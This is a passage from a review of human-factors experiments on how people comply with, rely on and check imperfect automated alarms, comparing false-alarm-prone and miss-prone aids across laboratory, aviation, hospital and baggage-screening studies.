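The third row covers the corresponding trials for the students without an aid. The tracking figures for the first two groups contradict the technical report's text. Lower error is better, so mean errors of 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect aid would imply that the perfect aid made tracking worse, but the text describes the difference as a probable improvement, just short of statistical significance. Dixon and colleagues may have swapped the two means. Either way, the mean error with the false-alarm-prone aid, 243, was well above both.

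As predicted, students with the miss-prone aid tracked the cursor less well than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge, but they responded just as quickly to its alarms. The response-time result comes from only seven students, who heard eight alarms each, after the researchers excluded one student for very poor tracking. Misses did not appear to reduce compliance, but there were too few data to detect a small effect.

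False alarms made students take about four times as long to respond to true alarms. They also seemed to reduce narrow reliance. If an aid never misses a failure, students have no reason to watch the gauge while it is silent. Yet students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the cursor worse than those with the perfect aid, both before anything had happened and in trials where the aid stayed silent throughout. Dixon and colleagues concluded that compliance and narrow reliance are not entirely independent, and that false alarms do more damage overall. The claim of greater damage is based on the gauge task, because tracking did not differ significantly between the two imperfect aids.

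How often the students agreed with the aid gives a more complicated picture.

| Agreement with the aid's | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms | – | 35% | – |
| Correct rejections | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Misses | – | – | 5% |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were slow to act on its alarms, as people often are after hearing too many false ones, but they still accepted 93% of the true alarms. They lost accuracy mainly because they also accepted 35% of the false ones. Dixon and colleagues saw this 35% as a sign of low compliance, since students rejected most of the false alarms. However, the same students reported a failure in only 8% of the normal trials when the aid was silent, so its alarms still influenced them strongly.

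Agreement after silence was almost the same with the false-alarm-prone aid (92%) as with the perfect one (93%), so by this measure false alarms did not reduce narrow reliance. The case for a crossover therefore depends on tracking, and students may have had a good reason to look at the gauge early. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded in nine trials out of ten, and nearly half of its alarms were false. A student who expected to check the next alarm could save time by reading the new safe value and range in advance. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but doubted it, because these students responded more slowly than the others. However, they might have been even slower without the preparation. Hiding the safe value and range until the alarm sounded would have shown whether students looked early to prepare or because they distrusted the silence.

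Both imperfect aids were also much less accurate than the students. A d′ of 3.03 with a neutral criterion means being right about 93% of the time, so a student would have done better to ignore a 60% reliable aid. The results might not apply to aids that are good enough to be useful.

### Aids that make both kinds of error

Outside the laboratory, few aids have a PPV or NPV of exactly 100%. Wiczorek and colleagues used the digit-search task described earlier to test whether the asymmetry would persist with less extreme values. They divided their 60 students into four groups of 15. For two groups, the cue had a PPV of 90% and an NPV of either 75% or 95%. For the other two, it had an NPV of 90% and a PPV of either 75% or 95%. Students gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for either kind of error.

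Changing the NPV had no significant effect on compliance, but changing the PPV affected narrow reliance. When the PPV was 95%, students became less ready to report a digit after a green cue, as they should have. When the PPV was 75%, a green cue had no detectable effect on their criterion, even though green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. A student with an unaided d′ of 1.2 should have raised their criterion by about 1.8 after a green cue. Response times showed the same asymmetry, but students' confidence ratings did not.

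Students in all four groups also did worse than the cue alone. In the last block, students with the weaker cues had an average d′ of 1.46, compared with 1.93 for the cues alone, and students with the stronger cues averaged 2.39, compared with 3.03. The weaker cues gave practiced students no significant benefit.

The effect of the PPV on narrow reliance is fairly strong evidence of a crossover, in which false alarms can weaken narrow reliance, because the NPV was the same in both groups and no second task complicated the measurement. The lack of any effect of the NPV on compliance is weaker evidence and does not show that misses leave compliance unchanged. With 15 students in each group, a simple comparison has only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The researchers also did not test whether one effect was larger than the other.

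In an experiment published in 2009, Stephen Rice had people search aerial photographs for weapons and found that false alarms and misses each reduced both compliance and narrow reliance. False alarms reduced compliance a great deal and narrow reliance somewhat less, and misses showed the opposite order. Rice and McCarley's *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011) again reported a one-sided pattern, in which false alarms reduced both responses and misses reduced only narrow reliance.

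A later experiment failed to reproduce the asymmetry. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, had people screen baggage alone or with an aid that was prone to either misses or false alarms. They varied the points for each outcome to make participants more or less ready to report a target. People with the miss-prone aid were quicker to report targets, as expected if they trusted its alarms more. But neither speed nor accuracy showed that false alarms were generally more harmful than misses.

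In the most recent test, *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (February 2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. They had 68 people monitor a simulated drone with an aid that warned of collisions. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more, in the narrow sense, on the false-alarm-prone one, but their trust fell by similar amounts with both. This supports the part of the prediction on which nearly all the experiments agree, that each kind of error mostly affects its own response. It does not show whether false alarms also weaken narrow reliance, because testing that requires a comparison with an aid that gives fewer false alarms and just as few misses. Dixon and colleagues' participants also agreed with silence more often when the aid was false-alarm-prone than when it was miss-prone.

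*Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* reports a similar result from a simulated farm vehicle, which participants steered by hand while an imperfect system warned of collisions. Their patterns of dependence on the system differed with the type of error and with whether the alarm was sounding. They also trusted the system less when its errors were recent.

### An experiment in which more false alarms helped

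*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) provides the strongest evidence against a general rule that false alarms are worse than misses. Student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying and watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were on conflicting paths. In the first experiment, the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses among 80 aircraft. In the second, with 12 new pilots, the researchers lowered the alert's threshold so that it made 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

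Pilots did better on both tasks with the second alert. Their d′ for detecting conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment, and their average tracking error fell from 274 to 245. The researchers attributed the better tracking to greater narrow reliance, because pilots who expected fewer misses had less reason to watch the traffic display. When the alert had only two levels, response times suggested that pilots complied more readily in the second experiment, even though more of the alarms were false.

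The improvement in detection is too large for the change in threshold to explain. The first alert had a d′ of 1.33 and the second 1.54. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, pilots who reached 1.89 by using the first alert ideally would have reached only about 2.0 with the second. Pilots who ignored the first alert and then used the second ideally would have reached about 2.25. Wickens and Colcombe suggested that pilots with more false alarms waited longer before responding, which gave conflicts more time to become obvious, but overall response times did not differ significantly. They acknowledged that the size of the benefit remained partly unexplained.

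The comparison is also between two experiments with 12 pilots each, and the researchers did not assign pilots to them at random. The two sets of pilots had similar experience but could have differed in skill or in how they approached the task. The paper calls the first alert "miss-prone", but its errors were evenly divided between misses and false alarms. The results are therefore some evidence that moving from a balanced alert to a moderately false-alarm-prone one can help, but they do not show how people would perform with an alert whose errors were mostly misses.

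### Why might false alarms weaken trust in silence?

One common explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A spoken alarm draws attention at once, and the person soon finds that nothing is wrong. A missed failure may be noticed only later or never. People would then judge an aid mostly by its false alarms, even when deciding whether to trust its silence. This could explain the results of Dixon and colleagues, although their students saw a red or green flash after every answer and knew in advance that the miss-prone aid would miss failures.

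That explanation fits Wiczorek and colleagues' results less well. Their cues were equally visible, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right, yet the asymmetry remained. They suggested that people might still pay closer attention to what happens after an alert, even if nothing on the screen makes it more noticeable. This is hard to test without measuring attention separately. Rice and McCarley found some support for the idea, since the asymmetry shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages. The 2018 baggage experiment is evidence that no such difference holds across all tasks.

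People also notice a false alarm only if they can find out that it is false. In an experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada, 50 people examined 340 sonar images for underwater mines. They gave a first answer, saw advice from an automated aid and from a supposed human partner whose answers the researchers had programmed, and then gave a final answer. The aid was right about 70% of the time. In one group it gave false alarms on 25% of the images and missed mines on 6%, and in the other group these figures were reversed. Trust in the aid declined during the session, but the kind of error did not significantly affect it.

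Participants may have taken many of the false alarms for real mines, because they had no feedback on their answers after the practice trials and sonar images are hard to interpret. The kind of error instead affected how they saw their human partner and themselves. Those with the miss-prone aid trusted the partner more and became more confident, perhaps because they or the partner found mines that the aid had not marked. The difference in trust in the partner was only just significant, and the researchers reported ratings of trust and confidence but not whether people followed the advice. Still, the result suggests that misses can be more noticeable than false alarms when people find the missed targets and cannot check the false alarms.

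Another possibility is that people are especially afraid of missing a target, so any doubt about the aid makes them stop relying on it when it gives no alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues considered this and cited a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey, in which a few misses had a disproportionate effect. Reducing the PPV from 90% to 70% lowered compliance by about a quarter, while reducing the NPV only from 98% to 93% lowered reliance by about as much.

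The two changes are similar in size when expressed as odds. A fall in the PPV from 90% to 70% reduces the odds that an alarm is right from 9 to 1 to 2.3 to 1. A fall in the NPV from 98% to 93% reduces the odds that silence is right from 49 to 1 to about 13 to 1. Each divides the odds by a little under four, and in the two-criterion model this ratio determines how far the criterion should move. People who treat alarms and silence alike should therefore show similar declines in compliance and narrow reliance, so this experiment is not evidence that narrow reliance is unusually fragile.

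Fear of missing a target would explain Wiczorek and colleagues' findings better, because green cues stopped influencing students when the PPV was low. But students lost the same number of points for misses and false alarms in that experiment, so they would have to have had this fear already. The researchers labeled the buttons "threat" and "no threat", which may have encouraged it. If the explanation is correct, narrow reliance should become more fragile when the penalty for misses is larger. Bartlett and McCarley varied the payoffs in their baggage task and found no general asymmetry under any of them. This counts against the explanation, although they did not design their study to test it.

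A third account is that people have one overall level of trust in the aid, rather than separate reactions to alarms and silence, and that every error lowers it. By itself, this account predicts that misses reduce compliance. Rice found this in 2009, but Dixon and colleagues and Wiczorek and colleagues did not. The account can explain a one-sided pattern only in combination with one of the other ideas, for example if false alarms lower overall trust more than misses do because people notice them more.

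The trust ratings Jackson and colleagues collected are hard to reconcile with this account. Trust fell about equally with both kinds of error, but people responded to alarms and silence in opposite ways. Overall trust might still influence behavior, but something else must determine whether people doubt the alarms or the silence. Knowing which error the aid usually makes would be enough to explain which one they doubt.

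In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) tested more directly whether trust mediated the effects of each error, that is, whether errors changed behavior by changing trust. They found that trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but their evidence favored no such mediation for the effect of misses on reliance. They concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust. People may watch the raw data of a miss-prone aid because they know it misses things, however they feel about it. Mediation analyses alone cannot establish this, because researchers measure trust and do not assign it.

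Distrust can spread from one device to another, however. In Jackson's master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (2026), participants monitored two drones while managing an automated collision-avoidance aid. When one drone had low reliability, people trusted and used the other one less, even though it was perfectly reliable. This makes it more plausible that people who distrust an aid's alarms also come to distrust its silence. But the two cases differ, because a person may reasonably suspect that two similar drones share a fault, while someone who knows that an aid never misses a target has no such reason to doubt its silence.

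No single explanation accounts for all of these results. An overall loss of trust, greater attention to alarms and preparation for the next check could all contribute, in a mix that depends on the task. Preparation can explain results only when people can look at the raw data before an alarm. It cannot explain Wiczorek and colleagues' results, because their images appeared after the cue and vanished after two seconds.

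### Why do the experiments disagree?

Researchers call very different aids "false-alarm-prone", which is part of the answer. The table gives the predictive values of the aids in three of the experiments. Those for Wickens and Colcombe are calculated from the counts for their two-level alerts.

| | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, false-alarm-prone | 56% | 100% |
| Dixon and colleagues, miss-prone | 100% | 56% |
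| Wiczorek and colleagues, low PPV | 75% | 90% |
| Wiczorek and colleagues, low NPV | 90% | 75% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, balanced | 78% | 71% |
| Wickens and Colcombe, false-alarm-prone | 72% | 82% |

When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold, the PPV fell by only 6 percentage points and the NPV rose by 11. Pilots therefore had little new reason to doubt the alarms and could justifiably watch the display less. Dixon and colleagues compared aids whose PPVs differed by 44 points. Both results could be right, since a few extra false alarms may do less harm than the misses they replace, while a great many do more. Wickens and Colcombe warned against applying their findings to systems in which well under half of the alarms are true.

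A predictive value of exactly 100% may also change what people do. If someone knows that an aid never gives a false alarm, they can act on every alarm without checking it. At 95%, they have to decide how much checking the remaining risk justifies. Extreme values make a selective effect easier to detect, but they may exaggerate how differently people treat alarms and silence when both are sometimes wrong.

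The experiments also measured narrow reliance differently. Dixon and colleagues inferred it from performance on a second task, whereas Wiczorek and colleagues calculated it from students' final answers. A person who glances at the gauge during silence and then agrees that nothing is wrong shows less reliance by the first measure but full reliance by the second. This seems to have happened with Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid, so using final answers would have led to a different conclusion from the same students.

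The effort of checking also matters. A false alarm takes little effort to dismiss if a glance at a red or green zone exposes it, but much more if the person has to do mental arithmetic while steering. Difficult checks also make a miss-prone alarm more demanding, because the person has to keep checking without a prompt. Which error takes up more attention also depends on how often the alarm sounds. In the eye-tracking experiment, pilots with the miss-prone alarm spent 7 percentage points more of their viewing time on the gauges in calm periods than those with the false-alarm-prone alarm, a difference of a little over four minutes in an hour. If each alarm took 7.5 seconds to check, the false-alarm-prone version would have to sound about 35 times an hour before the checks used up the time it saved. By this estimate, false alarms took up less attention than misses in calm periods. In busy periods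 the same pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm. For a failure that needs a response within seconds, the time saved in calm periods would not make up for that delay.

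## When do people obey an alarm, ignore it or check it first?

People who have heard many false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this "cry-wolf" effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984) and proposed that false alarms make people skeptical of later warnings and less sensitive to the danger itself. According to Mackie's briefing note on public warnings, *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), people usually respond just as readily to the next warning after a single false alarm if they understand what went wrong. But when false alarms are frequent, warnings prompt less and less protective action.

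Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings with different PPVs while they worked on a tracking task. Responses were fast when the PPV was high and mostly slow when it was low. At intermediate PPVs, response times fell into two clusters, which suggests that people chose either to respond at once or to delay. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, most responses were fast at PPVs of 39% and above and slow at 25%.

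A slow response to a warning can be reasonable. The participants earned bonuses for accurate tracking and for responding quickly to warnings, so interrupting tracking for a warning that was probably false could cost them money. Getty and colleagues judged their strategies "essentially optimal" for these payoffs.

### Responding to some alarms and not others

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding main task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students used probability matching, responding to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% responded to all alarms or to none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation on which the paper is based, Bliss (1993) reports that the alarm's urgency and the main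 task's difficulty also changed response rates, but only modestly.

For someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, matching is still a poor strategy when one error is worse than the other. The table shows the expected results for 100 alarms, 25 of them true, counting a false alarm as 1 unit of loss.

| Strategy | Correct decisions | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
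| Ignore every alarm | 75 | 25 | 125 |
| Respond to 25 alarms at random | 62.5 | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| Respond to every alarm | 25 | 75 | 75 |

The expected loss from matching always lies between the expected losses from responding to every alarm and responding to none, because each additional alarm that a person responds to at random changes the expected loss by the same amount. If responding to one more alarm reduces the expected loss, responding to all of them reduces it the most. Matching does as well as the better of the two extremes only when both have the same expected loss.

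People match their choices to the probabilities of the outcomes even when they have money at stake and there is no pattern to exploit, according to *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*. When someone describes the strategy of always choosing the likelier outcome, many of them rate it as better than matching. So they seem to match by intuition, without considering the alternative.

### Alarms in a simulated chemical plant

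Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students to find out what changes when people can check an alarm. The students played operators in a chemical plant. In one task, they worked out how much of a chemical to order by subtracting current stock from required stock. Meanwhile, an automatic quality control system inspected containers of the finished product and showed a green light for a good container or a red alarm for a faulty one. The students had five seconds to let each container pass or send it for rework.

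The quality control caught 80% of faulty containers and gave false alarms on 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the PPV from 10% to 90% by changing only how many containers were faulty, with a separate group of students for each level. The students practiced on 100 containers with feedback, and then the researchers told them exactly how often each kind of verdict was right. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points, a wrong one of either kind lost 2, and a correct order earned 1.5. The points counted toward the students' pay.

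The table shows the most common response to alarms in three of the experiments.

| Faulty containers | PPV | NPV | No check possible | Check possible | Check possible, extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% | Ignore | Check | Ignore |
| 18% | 30% | 93% | Ignore all or obey some | Check | Check |
| 33% | 50% | 86% | Obey some | Check | Check |
| 54% | 70% | 72% | Obey | Check | Obey |
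| 81% | 90% | 41% | Obey | Obey | Obey |

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 containers, they responded to only 16% of alarms at a PPV of 10%, but to almost all alarms at 70% and 90%. Students at the lower PPVs behaved very differently from one another, although their average response rates looked like nearly perfect probability matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 16 obeyed some and ignored others, and three obeyed nearly all.

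Even the students with a mixed strategy did not match their response rates to the PPV very closely. They responded to 20% of alarms at a PPV of 10%, 47% at 30% and 66% at 50%. The researchers counted the 47% as matching because it did not differ significantly from 30%, but it came from only five students. The usual description of people as probability matchers therefore fits this experiment less well than Bliss's. The practice with feedback and the exact figures may have helped more students see that an all-or-nothing strategy worked better.

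Ignoring the alarms was sensible for these students. At a PPV of 50%, obeying every alarm earned the same number of points as ignoring every alarm, and ignoring them left more time for orders. Ignoring alarms would not be sensible in a real plant if a miss did much more harm than a false alarm.

Students were more reluctant to overrule a green light. In the group with the most faulty containers, 59% of green lights were wrong, so students would have earned the most by sending every container for rework. Only two of the ten students sent nearly all of them.

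### The effect of being able to check

In the second experiment, 80 other students could open a menu and look at a heat image that always showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on orders. The researchers expected students to check most at a PPV of 50% and to keep ignoring alarms that were nearly always false.

When students could check alarms, they checked most of them at every PPV up to 70%. At PPVs of 10% and 30%, only two students ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block, and nobody ignored nearly all of them. Being able to check almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect, because students checked alarms they would otherwise have ignored. They also made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They were right about 98% of alarms at a PPV of 10% but only 82% at 70%, because they checked nearly all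 of the alarms at 10% and obeyed many of those at 70% without checking.

Checking took time from the other task. At the three lowest PPVs, students sent an average of 60.5 correct orders per block, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. The 14 missing orders would have earned 21 points. Manzey and colleagues called the frequent checks of alarms with a very low PPV "over-checking", but judging by the points, most of it seems to have been worthwhile. At a PPV of 30%, students who could check earned about 48 points more per block on the alarms than they would have by ignoring them all, but at 10% they earned only about 13 more. Checking therefore appears to have produced a clear net gain at 30% and a small net loss at 10%. These are rough estimates, because the order figures average three groups and come from two separate experiments.

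Students were also more willing to risk obeying a false alarm than ignoring a true one, although both errors lost them the same number of points. At a PPV of 90%, most responses were direct rework orders, even though one alarm in ten was false. At 10%, ignoring an alarm carried the same one-in-ten risk of error, but students nearly always checked. The researchers suggested that the story about a chemical plant may have made misses seem worse, or that people find it easier to excuse an error they made by following an aid than one they made by ignoring it. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It may also exaggerate how readily people obey, because obeying took only a couple of clicks, whereas responding to a real alarm can involve a lot of work.

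A longer check made little difference. In the third experiment, checking meant inspecting both temperature and pressure, which took the 60 students about 14 seconds. They checked somewhat less often than the students in the second experiment, particularly after green lights, but the pattern across PPVs stayed the same. Only three students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. The group sent an average of 59 orders, about the same as in the first block of the second experiment, so the extra effort does not seem to have lowered their scores much.

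### Checking under heavy workload

The fourth experiment added a third task, in which 60 students exchanged the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in the right order. The 12 students whose alarms had a PPV of 10% now ignored most of them, and three ignored more than 90%. At 70%, students obeyed most alarms without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at 30% and 50%, where it was less certain whether an alarm was true or false.

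People also checked less often in the absence of an alarm when their workload was higher. In the second experiment, without the extra task, students checked none of the green lights when the NPV was 98% and about 40% when it was 93%. With the extra task, they checked only about 9% when the NPV was 93%.

Heavy workload therefore made students act more often on whichever answer was more likely, without checking the evidence. The extra task also meant that they lost more points by taking time to check, because orders and coolant together earned about 160 points per block, compared with about 90 for orders alone in the second experiment. Manzey and colleagues considered the behavior at extreme PPVs more rational than before. However, they compared separate experiments, and the fourth had only 12 students at each PPV, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

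In the US Army study by Ranes and colleagues, the aviators' workload predicted their behavior, but their trust did not. They managed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. If their performance on a task dropped too far, a prompt suggested handing that task over. The average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed the prompt and 15.9 when they did not. They used the automation about equally often at 70% and 90% reliability, perhaps because five-minute trials gave them little chance to notice the difference.

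The aviators were accepting help with a task, not judging whether an alarm was true. A prompt also appeared only after their performance had dropped, so they may have followed it because they could see they were struggling. The study therefore supports the general point that busy people hand over more to automation, but not the specific finding about checks. Even without a prompt, the aviators' use of automation depended on the task. They switched it on themselves in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking a target, but in only about 25 for communications or for monitoring the system. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier.

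### Do air traffic controllers ignore false alerts?

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are about to come too close, and the controller also has the raw data, a radar display showing where both are. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities to see whether and when aircraft changed course. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities with a higher share of false alerts, controllers were no more likely to miss a true alert or respond to it late, and aircraft did not come too close more often. The researchers concluded that the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent".

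Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. This is reassuring about safety, but it makes the data less informative about alarms, because a controller who has already seen the conflict doesn't need to decide whether to believe the alert. Conflicts that controllers had overlooked would be a better test. With only five facilities, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect. The overall PPV of 53% is well above the levels at which most of Manzey's students ignored alarms, even when busy.

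Other alerting systems are much worse. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were of no use to en-route controllers. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so the figures can't show whether controllers ignored alerts because so many were false. For *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African upper airspace and classified 313 as false, a PPV of 0.6%. A controller there could reasonably expect the next alert to be false as well. *The impacts of systematic false alarms* points out that the danger may extend to other warnings with the same sound. The American results are no evidence that controllers would keep responding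 to a system like this one.

### When checking fails

Access to the raw data helps only if people look at it. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) filmed nurses in a children's hospital for *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*. Fewer than 1% of the alarms from bedside monitors required any action, and nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond. According to *Alarm fatigue*, a Fierce Healthcare news article on the study, the 38 nurses responded faster early in a shift, when they had only one patient, when the alarm signaled a lethal heart rhythm, and when they had already dealt with an alarm that needed intervention.

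One would expect these differences if workload and experience with false alarms both affect checking. But nurses with only one patient, or with an earlier alarm that needed action, may also have been looking after sicker children. That would have given them good reason to respond faster, whatever they thought of the alarms.

Some nurses silence alarms without checking them first. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* reports interviews with intensive-care nurses, one of whom said that if the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there for several days, they would simply silence it. Another described a patient whose blood pressure suddenly fell while a colleague had her back turned. Someone had silenced the blood-pressure alarm, so the staff did not notice in time, though they managed to resuscitate the patient. These accounts illustrate how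 silencing a repeated false alarm can also silence a later true one, but interviews can't show how common such cases are.

Other checks are too incomplete to show whether an alarm is true. In Manzey's third experiment, a student needed both the temperature and the pressure to know whether a container was faulty. An operator who looked only at the temperature could dismiss a true alarm and believe that they had checked it properly. A completed check in the experiments always revealed the truth, so they probably overstate how much checking helps, although they do show when people choose to check. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students could see the gauge but still accepted 35% of the aid's false alarms, perhaps because the gauge was so hard to read.

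An alarm can also direct a check to the wrong place. At some airports, an explosives detector draws a red frame around a suspicious area in a bag's X-ray image, and a security screener decides whether the alarm is justified. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, 2025) tested 112 professional screeners on this task and analyzed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds per image to look for bombs, guns and knives. The detector marked 48 of 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms, so its PPV was 60%.

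The three groups of screeners differed only in where the wrong alarms appeared. In the first group, they were all on harmless bags. In the second, they were all misplaced, on bags with a gun or knife in a different part of the image. In the third, half were of each kind. Screeners who saw misplaced alarms missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives than the first group did. There was no such clear pattern for guns, which are easier to see. Screeners in all three groups found at least 90% of the bombs.

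Screeners recognized most of the wrong alarms as wrong, so obeying those alarms does not explain the missed knives. They seem to have rejected the alarm and then failed to find the knife elsewhere in the bag. An alarm can therefore cause a miss even when the person is right to reject it. The screeners may have stopped searching too soon, though average response times did not differ significantly between groups. Only an experiment that recorded where they looked could show what happened.

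The size of the effect is harder to interpret. Half of the 32 images with knives had a misplaced alarm in the second group and only a quarter did in the third, yet the two groups detected knives about equally well. If each misplaced alarm did the same harm, the third group's loss should have been half the second group's. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the second group adapted to their detector. Every wrong alarm in that group came with a weapon somewhere else, so it was always worthwhile to keep searching after rejecting one. A wrong alarm from a real detector doesn't guarantee that there is a weapon elsewhere. Weapons were also far more common in the study than at an airport, and the researchers expect screeners to do worse when weapons are rare.

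They recommend that the first screener no longer decide what to do about these alarms. Every bag with an alarm would go to a second search, where staff test for traces of explosives or open the bag by hand. The first screener would still inspect all images for weapons and for bombs that the detector misses. With a false alarm rate of 5%, staff would have to search one in twenty harmless bags. For alarms that people cannot check, Manzey and colleagues similarly recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm if a miss would be much worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots usually have such orders for warnings from their collision-avoidance system.

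## Does higher risk make people check more?

Most people in these experiments could lose only points or a little money, whereas an airport screener who dismisses a true alarm may let a bomb onto an aircraft. One might expect people to check an aid more carefully when an error would have worse consequences. Whether they should depends on what "risk" means, because researchers have used the word for how serious an error's consequences are, for the probability of the dangerous event, and for danger to the person who decides.

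The value of a check depends on how likely it is to prevent an error and how harmful that error would be. Suppose an aid has a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and one case in ten is a target. The loss is 1 unit for a false alarm, 5 for a miss and 0.2 for a check, which always reveals the truth. The table shows how different increases in risk change what is worth checking when a person has no other information.

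| Situation | Value of checking an alarm | Value of checking silence | Worth checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.06 | Alarms |
| Targets are five times as common | 0.10 | 0.50 | Silence |
| A miss costs five times as much | 0.50 | 0.30 | Both |
| Both errors cost five times as much | 2.50 | 0.30 | Both |
| Both errors and the check cost five times as much | 2.50 | 0.30 | Alarms |

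When targets become more common, alarms are more often true and silence is more often wrong, so the person should shift their checks from alarms to silence. When a miss does more harm, only silence becomes more worth checking. In the last row, a check counts as a loss of 1 unit because time has also become more valuable, and the best policy is the same as at the start. Personal danger has no row of its own because the calculation is the same whoever suffers the harm. Danger should matter only if it changes how bad an error seems or how hard checking is.

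### Cancer screening or tissue sorting

Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification*, tried to change perceived risk by changing the story around a task. Seventy-two students at two Israeli universities saw a blurred grid of nine digits for one second and had to decide whether it contained a 3. An aid's output appeared below the image. The students could answer at once or give up 2 points to see the image for another three seconds. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, and their total score determined a bonus payment.

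In the high-risk version, the task was cancer screening with an alarm system, which showed a red bar for "target" and a green one for "no target". In the low-risk version, students sorted two kinds of tissue with a decision aid, which showed a dark blue bar for "tissue A" (the 3 was present) and a light blue one for "tissue B". Each student practiced without an aid, then used one of three aids for two blocks of 80 images. The six groups averaged 12 students each.

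| Aid | PPV | NPV | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| False-alarm-prone | 60% | 80% | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| Miss-prone | 80% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 65% |

The values in the last three columns are based on the assumption that half the images contained a 3, which is probably what an "error base rate" of 0.5 means in the paper. On that assumption, the aids differed in sensitivity as well as threshold. The neutral aid had a d′ of about 1.7 and the other two only about 1.0, so any comparison with the neutral aid mixes the effect of the kind of error with that of a less sensitive aid.

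The points were the same in both stories, so a student who wanted only to maximize points should have checked equally often in both. A correct answer was worth 20 points more than a wrong one, and a second look raised the expected score only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose a student had a d′ of 1.2 after the first look, similar to students in the earlier digit-search experiment, and combined what they saw ideally with the aid's verdict. They would be right 83% of the time after a verdict with a predictive value of 80%, and 74% of the time after one with a predictive value of 60%. If a second look raised both figures to 90%, checking routinely would raise their expected score after the 60% verdicts but lower it after the 80% verdicts. They could do better still by checking only the images that left them in doubt.

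Wiczorek and Meyer found four significant effects on how often students checked. The p-values below are calculated from their F statistics. Partial η² is the share of variation an effect explains, excluding variation explained by the other effects.

| Effect | F | p | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story: more checks in cancer screening | F(1,66) = 4.23 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Verdict: more checks after "no target" or "tissue B" | F(1,66) = 16.75 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |
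| Story × aid | F(2,66) = 3.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Story × verdict: the story mattered more after "no target" | F(1,66) = 5.26 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of risk. According to its abstract, higher risk led to more checks with all three aids, with the largest effect for the false-alarm-prone one, but according to the results, checking varied with risk only with that aid. The second account matches the description of the group averages, but the interaction behind it is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level (F = 3.14, p = 0.0498).

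The experiment's best-known finding is that, under high risk, students with the false-alarm-prone aid checked both kinds of verdict often, while students with the miss-prone aid mostly checked "no target". Under low risk, students with the false-alarm-prone aid checked much less, and about equally after both verdicts. The interaction between story, aid and verdict was not significant, so this pattern lacks statistical support. The interaction between aid and verdict was not significant either, so there is no firm evidence even that students directed their checks at the less trustworthy verdicts.

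Students who sorted tissue with the false-alarm-prone aid checked less than any other group, although 40% of its "tissue A" verdicts were wrong. A student trying to earn points had more reason to check those verdicts than the neutral aid's. In a group of about 12, a few students who decided never to check could have lowered the average considerably. The apparent effect of risk may therefore come as much from unusually little checking in this group as from extra caution in another.

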